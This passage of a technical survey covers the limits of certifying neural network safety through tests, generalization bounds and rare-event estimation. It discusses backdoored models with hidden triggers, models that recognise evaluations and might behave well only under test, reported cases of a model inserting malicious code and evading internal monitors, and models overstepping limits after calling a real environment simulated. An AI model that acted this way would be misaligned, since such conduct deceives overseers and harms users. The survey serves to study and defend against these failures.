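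A stand-in classifier that uses only the short part of the input avoids the problem. It has a short code and agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs, so the disagreement bound can certify the original. A PAC-Bayes bound can also succeed if Q varies the noise weights enough to blur what they have stored, but it then certifies only the average over Q. Suzuki and Wang's bound fails here because the long random noise makes every example different.

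### No measure is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*. For networks large enough to fit almost any labels, a bound that uses only the training set and the trained network can't be close to the true error for every training procedure and every source of data.

Suppose a network gives the right yes-or-no label to all 50,000 of its training photographs. Its true error is zero if it also labels every other photograph correctly, but 50% if a coin toss decides the right label for each of those. The training set and the network are the same either way, so a formula that uses nothing else gives the same number in both cases.

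An Occam bound can give a low error bound when the network has a short code, because such a network would almost never fit 50,000 labels decided by coin tosses. If the code is long, the bound is high even when the network is accurate. Occam bounds therefore remain valid under the theorem, but some accurate networks will never get a good certificate from them.

Knowing the training procedure does not always make a tight bound possible. Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if a procedure does well enough on certain sources of data, no bound tailored to it can be tight for every source.

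Neither result applies to a held-out test, because the test uses labels that played no part in training. Nor do they apply to Suzuki and Wang's bound, which uses the entropy of the true distribution, but nobody knows that entropy for photographs or text. Both results still apply to a bound that adds only unlabelled data, because fresh photographs without labels would look the same even if coin tosses had decided their correct labels. A disagreement bound can therefore be tight only if the stand-in already has a good certificate of its own.

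## Do the tested inputs represent the inputs met in use?

Held-out tests and Occam bounds certify a network only for the distribution their examples came from. In use, the network may receive different inputs, or the same inputs in different proportions.

### What carries over

Suppose 10,000 tests without a failure have put a network's failure rate on the test distribution below 0.03%. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is below 0.3%, because each failing input adds at most ten times as much to the failure rate in use as it does in testing.

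A second rule uses the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If that distance is 2%, the failure rate in use is at most 2.03%. Srivastava applies this rule to testers who know the distribution in use only approximately. It still works when some inputs are new, such as questions about an event that happened after the tests. The tenfold rule fails in that case because such inputs are infinitely more likely in use than in testing.

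Both rules work equally well for Occam bounds. But each needs a number that describes the inputs in use, and neither the tests nor the training data supply it.

### Two models with the same test results

Srivastava calculates how wrong a tester can be without such a number. Let ε be the probability of a trigger in testing and δ its probability in use. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs on every input except the triggers. Let L be the gap between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss elsewhere. If it always causes harm on triggers and never otherwise, L is 1. The argument has three steps:

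1. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of m random tests contains a trigger.
2. In that case both models produce the same results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The models' true average losses in use differ by at least δL, so the errors of that one estimate for the two models add up to at least δL.

Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

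(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The three steps give (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, which is twice Srivastava's bound. Srivastava gets the smaller bound by first converting the tester's estimate into a choice between the two models.

Suppose m = 10,000 tests, ε = 0.00001 (one trigger in 100,000 test inputs), L = 1, and half of the inputs in use are triggers. The chance that no test contains a trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. In use, the safe model never fails and the unsafe one fails half the time. Srivastava's formula gives an expected error of at least 11 percentage points, and the stronger version gives at least about 23. A tester who ran no tests and always guessed 25% would be wrong by 25 points for either model, so the 10,000 tests reduce the expected error by at most about 2 points.

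The certificate from those tests is still correct, because the unsafe model fails on 0.001% of test inputs, below the certified 0.03%. But its failure rate in use is 50,000 times higher.

Finding this trigger takes 100,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 300,000. The tester would then know only that the trigger exists. The harm it will do depends on δ, which no number of tests from the old distribution can measure.

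Srivastava's models are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces them. But the argument doesn't require a model to have a hidden purpose. Its conditions are all met if, for example, snow is rare in a car's test data but common where the owner lives.

### Testers who choose their inputs

A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can collect snowy pictures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Srivastava proves that such choices don't help when the triggers are scattered over all inputs without a pattern. In the construction, a random rule makes each input a trigger with probability ε, so every new input has the same chance of being one, however cleverly the tester picks it. After m choices, the expected error in the worst case is still at least

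(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This formula contains ε where the earlier one had δ, so with the same numbers the minimum error is about two in a million, some 50,000 times smaller than the 11 percentage points for random testing. Triggers without any pattern are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so they can't do much harm. The theorem leaves open whether clever testing can reveal a large risk.

Triggers can be common in use and still impossible to find only if someone has a secret that lets them construct the triggers. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every input in use could then be a trigger while an efficient tester without the secret would almost never find one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had already proved, under similar assumptions, that a dishonest developer can plant behaviour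 in a classifier that no efficient black-box test can find. These results matter to a buyer who doesn't trust the developer, but they have little bearing on naturally occurring inputs such as snow.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a limit on such hiding. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples, and these labels mark the inputs that should trigger the planted behaviour. A training procedure that plants the behaviour has learned from labelled examples to recognise the triggers. A defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn to recognise them too.

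Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule for the triggers was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggers. Kaneko treats finding such a set as a separate problem, but this is the entire difficulty for a tester who has never seen the trigger. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the behaviour directly into the weights.

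### Does access to the internals remove the problem?

Srivastava's white-box result is more optimistic. It assumes a probe that reads the network's activations and reports whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with at most a probability η of a larger error, the theorem asks for

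m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from use, and as many from testing. A probe that is right on 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs has a quality of 0.8. For an accuracy of five percentage points with 95% confidence, it would need about 62,000 samples of each kind.

This formula doesn't include the rarity of triggers in testing, but it gets around the barrier only if the tester knows γ, the share of triggers that the probe detects. Measuring γ requires a collection of triggers, and a probe that detects the ones the tester planted may well miss one that the tester doesn't know about.

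The theorem also assumes that the tester has samples from use, which the black-box tester in Srivastava's first theorem did not have. Anyone who has such samples and can judge the network's outputs on them can average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples are enough for the same accuracy and confidence, without a probe or access to the weights. So most of the improvement comes from the samples. A probe would be more useful where nobody can judge the outputs, for example when the harm appears only months later.

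The proof also contains an error. One step derives the loss on triggers multiplied by the triggers' share of all inputs, but the result is written as the loss on triggers alone. Suppose 20% of inputs in use are triggers, the network fails on all of them and on nothing else, and the probe is the one with a quality of 0.8. Even if the tester measures losses on inputs from use, Srivastava's estimate settles at about 11% instead of 20%, and collecting more samples doesn't correct it. Weighting each group's average loss by the group's size would fix the error, but the proof would still need the two assumptions.

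### A hundred more bits

A complexity bound can't exclude triggers either, because a trigger adds so little to the length of the model's description, as with the classifier that errs after forty ones. Suppose a language model writes sound code, and a variant does the same until a certain date and then inserts security flaws. The original model already encodes what a security flaw looks like, so the extra rule only has to specify the date, a comparison and which existing ability to use afterwards. Sixteen bits can pick out any day in a span of 179 years, so 100 bits is a reasonable allowance for the whole rule.

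LLaMA2-70B's 140-billion-bit description adds about 0.20 to the training error, and another 100 bits would add 0.00000000007. Even for a 10,000-bit adaptor trained on 50,000 examples, another 100 bits would raise the added term only from 26.3 to 26.5 percentage points. No regulator could set a limit that accepts the version without the extra bits and rejects the version with them.

If all the training examples come from before the date, both versions make the same errors on them and would make the same errors on fresh examples from the same source, so the bound's certificate is true for both. The same holds for the behaviour planted by Goldwasser and colleagues' method, since a classifier that differs from the original only on inputs nobody can find has practically the same error on ordinary data.

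If training picked models at random with the prior weights of the Occam bound, the extra 100 bits would make it pick the version with this date rule 2^100 (about 10^30) times less often than the version without it. That is a good reason not to expect this exact rule to arise by accident. But there could be around 2^100 different rules of that length, so the calculation doesn't show that a model is unlikely to have some rule of this kind. It also doesn't apply if somebody planted the rule or if the training data rewarded it.

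### Recognising a test

The worst trigger for a tester would be the absence of a test. A model that could always tell tests from real use, and misbehaved only in real use, would pass any number of tests, with an ε of zero and a δ of one.

Researchers began to measure this ability systematically in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents with tools.

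Some models also mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested it for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These rates are lower limits on how often the models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that down.

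Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer tests and 746 transcripts. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability, such as whether the output would serve a real user or a grader. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three companies' model families.

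A score of 0.89 is far from perfect recognition, but it may be enough for a trigger. This illustration assumes that a model rates how much each input looks like real use, and that its ratings for tests and for real inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. If the model misbehaved only above a rating that one test in 100,000 would exceed, it would misbehave on about 0.6% of real inputs. It would have a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, and its failure rate in use would be 19 times the certified limit. Nobody has shown a model doing this. Li and colleagues also calculated their scores from a handful of yes-or-no answers, from which we can't tell how well a model separates the most extreme cases.

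Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are worse at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, with up to 32 billion weights each. Only 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of their success came from recognising the format. When real requests could look like benchmark questions and test questions could look like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

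That eases the worry that a model understands its situation, but it is less reassuring for a certificate. A model that behaves well on neatly formatted questions and badly on messy ones will pass a neatly formatted test, whether or not it understands its situation. But the remedy is simple, since a tester who knows about the format can change it.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better under observation, they should have complied more often when told that the situation was real than when told about the grader. One model, Qwen2-7B,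 became 30 percentage points more compliant when told that the situation was hypothetical. A sentence in the prompt can therefore shift the failure rate, but the researchers stated the situation instead of leaving the models to infer it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7–49 billion weights and found that all of them represent the difference between evaluation and deployment in some of their layers. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered such representations and changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. This difference is a better starting point for a probe than an unknown trigger, because testers can collect examples of both evaluation and deployment inputs.

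The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was much more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to express awareness that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. In the terms of Srivastava's theorem, Apollo could not rule out that ε was far below δ.

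Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra tried to slip malicious code into a software project outside its task. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it might have held back in a real one. But the Institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model knew it was a test.

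### Sampling real use

Srivastava's first theorem assumes that the tester never sees an input from use, but a developer often can. In one method, which Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025, the developer takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write a new one. This tests the model on real requests before its release.

The replayed conversations still differ from the ones the new model will have, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Having the new model rewrite up to the last nine messages hardly reduced that share. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, which a developer may have but an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

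Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But an AI company's staff may not set the same tasks as its customers. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

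After release, a developer can draw a random sample of actual conversations and have people review them. The zero-failure bound then applies to actual use. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 conversations sampled from one week, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of that week's conversations contained harm the reviewers would recognise. A model's ability to recognise tests doesn't bias this estimate, provided the developer picks the sample after the model has replied.

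Sampling real conversations works best where Srivastava's bound is most alarming. A trigger that occurs in 1% of real conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 299, even if it is so rare in testing that finding it there would take 300,000 tests.

The certificate covers only the period the sample came from, so it can't exclude a rule that takes effect next month. If sampling continues, reviewers would notice such a rule soon after it takes effect, as long as the harm is visible in the conversation. Noticing it then helps only if the harm can be reversed, and random samples are of little use against a single act that can't be undone.

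Monitoring every interaction covers more of the inputs met in use. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra can operate tools, and has people who can stop its internal workloads. But as Transformer notes, OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour or intervene only after the harm has happened. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. To know how much protection a monitor adds, a developer would have to measure the share of harmful actions it stops, using actions similar to those that occur in use. Testing the monitor therefore raises the same difficulty as testing the model, because the tested actions may not represent those that occur in use.

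Sampling after release also means that some users encounter a failure before reviewers do. If a model handles a million conversations a day and 1% contain a trigger that always leads to harm, reviewing a few hundred of them will probably reveal the problem, but until then 10,000 conversations a day will lead to harm. Releasing the model to 1% of users first would cut that to about 100 a day, if those users send the same kinds of input as everyone else.

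## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

Random testing can't measure very rare failures, even when the tester knows exactly which inputs a network will receive. In 65,536 random tests, a network that fails once in ten million inputs and one that fails once in ten billion would almost always both show no failures. Certifying a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure.

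Researchers have therefore tried to get more information out of each run. Some extrapolate from near-failures, some steer the sampling towards failures, and ARC calculates averages from the network's weights. Each method produces an estimate, but the estimate is a certificate only if it has an error bound and a stated confidence that the bound holds.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A chatbot picks its words at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They can measure it for every prompt they test, even if every reply in the test is harmless, and they use the measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than they tested.

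The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the top end approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, a Gumbel tail means that for high scores

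ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line, so they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 when prompts are ten times rarer. The line continues this halving, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach 10^−2 and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1. A developer who saw no harm in a test of 1,000 prompts would expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to get a harmful reply about one time in ten.

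Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the network. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

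Individual errors varied widely around the average. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. When the method used 900 prompts to predict the outcome for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. An underestimate of the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

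The same line can forecast how many prompts will exceed a given danger level when none did in the test. The typical error was a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of at least 2,000. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

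Part of this evidence could support a certificate. If 1,000 independent prompts all have elicitation probabilities below 10^−4, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of prompts from the same source exceed that level. Any estimate extrapolated beyond the test is a forecast, and the method gives no margin of error for it. The longest forecasts covered roughly a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kinds of prompt change.

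The fit would also miss a trigger, such as a password that makes the model always comply. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the password. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt. Its ten highest scores would then come from ordinary prompts, which carry no information about the password, so the fitted line would be the same whether or not the password existed.

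### Steering the sampling towards failures

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution, q, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution, p. It then corrects for the change by giving each input x a weight of p(x)/q(x):

P(failure) = the average, over inputs drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

If q makes a failing input 1,000 times as likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is therefore right on average for any q that can produce every failing input.

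Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating rare failures at ARC on three small trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. A network "failed" when it ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happens on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran each network on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,536 runs.

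They built q in two ways. The simpler method treats each input position separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those with a high target score. It can therefore find cases where the score depends on a combination of tokens, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two input tokens match.

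Both methods need to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given output, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output bits as random gives an easy estimate of that output's probability, 2^−256.

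For this reason, they also study activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the network's activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure. Their main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the 512 activations from which the network computes its final scores. It splits each set of activations into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.

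Recombining the parts helps most if both contribute equally to the failure. About 32,000 runs could then reveal an event with a probability of one in a billion. If only one part matters, the method still needs about a billion runs. It also assumes that the parts are independent, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

The table gives each method's average loss (lower is better). The last column gives the typical factor by which the estimate is wrong, calculated from a related measure, the average squared error of the logarithm.

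| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

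Importance sampling gave the best estimates at every network size, and its random-walk version was best on the largest network. The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost always find no failures. More runs improved Quadratic Logit Decomposition only up to a point, and it remained less accurate than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

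All these figures make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They needed some adjustment because many estimates were exactly zero, which made their loss infinite. A tester who already knew the true probabilities of comparable failures would have less need for an estimate.

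*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects to this adjustment and uses a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. On the same benchmark, it found that unadjusted importance-sampling estimates often collapse to zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate those tokens' probabilities.

Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10^−9 is the product of nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with activations drawn from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates roughly alike, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer networks and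 tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition won because its errors are mostly overestimates.

Parulekar and Liu describe their method as estimation, not certification. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, where the method uses it, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also uncertain at such low probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

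### Rare replies from larger models

A tester may instead want to know how often a chatbot gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The randomness then comes from the choice of words, and the tester can change q by changing the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the model's activations along the direction associated with refusal. The altered model gives harmful replies more often, and importance sampling weights them by how likely the original model was to write them. With 1,000 replies per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling. Importance sampling's advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for rarer behaviour.

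*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights instead. It identifies under-coverage as the main danger, meaning that q can make some failures common while leaving others rare.

This method can give a misleadingly low estimate. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in English with probability 10^−6 and in French with probability 10^−5. The altered model gives the English reply half the time but the French one with probability only 10^−7. Among 1,000 replies, about 500 will be the English one, each with a weight of 2 × 10^−6, so the estimate will be close to 10^−6. The true rate is eleven times higher, but nothing in the sample would indicate this. In about one in 10,000 samples of this size, a French reply will turn up with a weight of 100 and push the estimate to about 10%. The estimates are right on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

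Because of this asymmetry, importance sampling can certify danger by putting a lower bound on the failure rate. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. A tester who gets an estimate of one in a million can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least one in 20 million.

A certificate of safety needs an upper limit on the failure rate, so the tester must know that q covers every kind of failure. If every failing input were at least 1,000 times as likely under q as in use, 10,000 samples from q without a failure would put the failure rate in use below three in ten million. But nobody can check that condition for undiscovered failures, such as one triggered by a password that the altered model never encounters.

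### Deducing the average from the weights

ARC's third approach needs no sampled inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers networks of the basic kind that Bollig defines, with n numbers in every layer and weights drawn at random. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights, when its inputs are random numbers from a standard bell curve.

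The method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations through the network. The summary consists of cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which describe how the activations vary separately and together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

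1. Start with the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations.
2. At each table of weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This is ordinary algebra, because each new number is a weighted sum of old ones.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a short series of polynomials suited to a bell curve, and use it to estimate the cumulants of the results.
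4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the estimated averages there.

A tiny network shows where the errors come from. Let r again be the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and let the network compute r(r(x) − r(y)) for two independent bell-curve inputs. The average of r(x) is 0.399 and its variance is 0.341, so the difference r(x) − r(y) has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. The difference does not follow a bell curve, but assuming that it does gives an estimated average output of 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high.

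The difference is zero too often to follow a bell curve, and tracking higher cumulants would correct some of the resulting error. The error is also smaller in wider networks, because a sum of hundreds of nearly independent terms is much closer to a bell curve than a difference of two terms. For a fixed depth, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked.

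To get this result, ARC had to calculate the terms involving each activation's own variance separately. Cutting the series short adds little error for the covariance between two different activations, which is small in a wide network, but an activation's variance is not small, and the error left there doesn't shrink with width. When ARC removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

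Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², which takes about n²/ε² operations for a network of width n. ARC proves that the best version of its method needs only about n/ε² operations once the required error is small enough, a factor of n fewer. This goes further than the matching sampling principle, which requires only that deduction do as well as sampling.

The proof applies to polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU, the function r. On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the version that used the most computation did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's program does less well when measured by running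 time, because minor operations that hardly affect the count take up most of the time.

### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on rare events, ARC replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it outperformed sampling and three other alternatives down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

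The theorem doesn't guarantee this success. It limits the absolute error, and an error of 0.001 would hide the difference between a probability of one in a million and zero. The evidence for rare events comes from 205 random networks across seven ranges of probability.

The theorem also gives the error averaged over random choices of weights. If the average squared error is ε², at most 5% of such networks can have an error above 4.5ε. This could serve as a certificate for a randomly drawn network, but calculating it requires a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The guarantee doesn't cover trained networks or networks with planted triggers, because their weights aren't drawn at random.

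ARC proposes separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a remainder that the estimator can treat as random. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of the training. The method would also need a mathematical description of the inputs, which a developer has for a board game but not for conversations with the public.

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a developer can train a network to lower an estimated loss without running it on examples. ARC used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the network's weights became less random as it learned.

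### A contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders in May 2026. Beyond rarity, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the reason that a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by staged tests of whether it would undermine human control. Contestants submit a program that reads a random network's weights and predicts its average activations within a fixed computing budget. According to AIcrowd, the website that runs the contest with ARC, any method is allowed, including sampling. The score is the squared error in the last layer, reduced by up to half for using less than the full budget.

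Depth is the main difficulty. ARC conjectures that its method's squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 deep, so L/n was 1/8, compared with 1/64 in the four-layer experiments. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a change to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which brings L/n back to 1/64. In both phases the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

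*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), records that the first phase closed in August after a final rescoring on public networks. One entry from that phase suggests that sampling can still be improved. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling on the 50 public networks. The squared error was 2.7 times lower, and part of the improvement in score comes from the discount for unused computing.

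The program runs every network on the same inputs, regardless of its weights, and multiplies the weights by a faster method than usual. The inputs are spaced so evenly that they give exact averages for simple polynomials. This method is useful for estimating an average, but a fixed set of inputs can miss a trigger as easily as a random one.

A team can therefore score well without using deduction, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards separate prizes for ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. The second phase of the contest accepts entries until 17 October 2026. The organisers will then rank the teams on networks that no contestant has seen, which will also have random weights.
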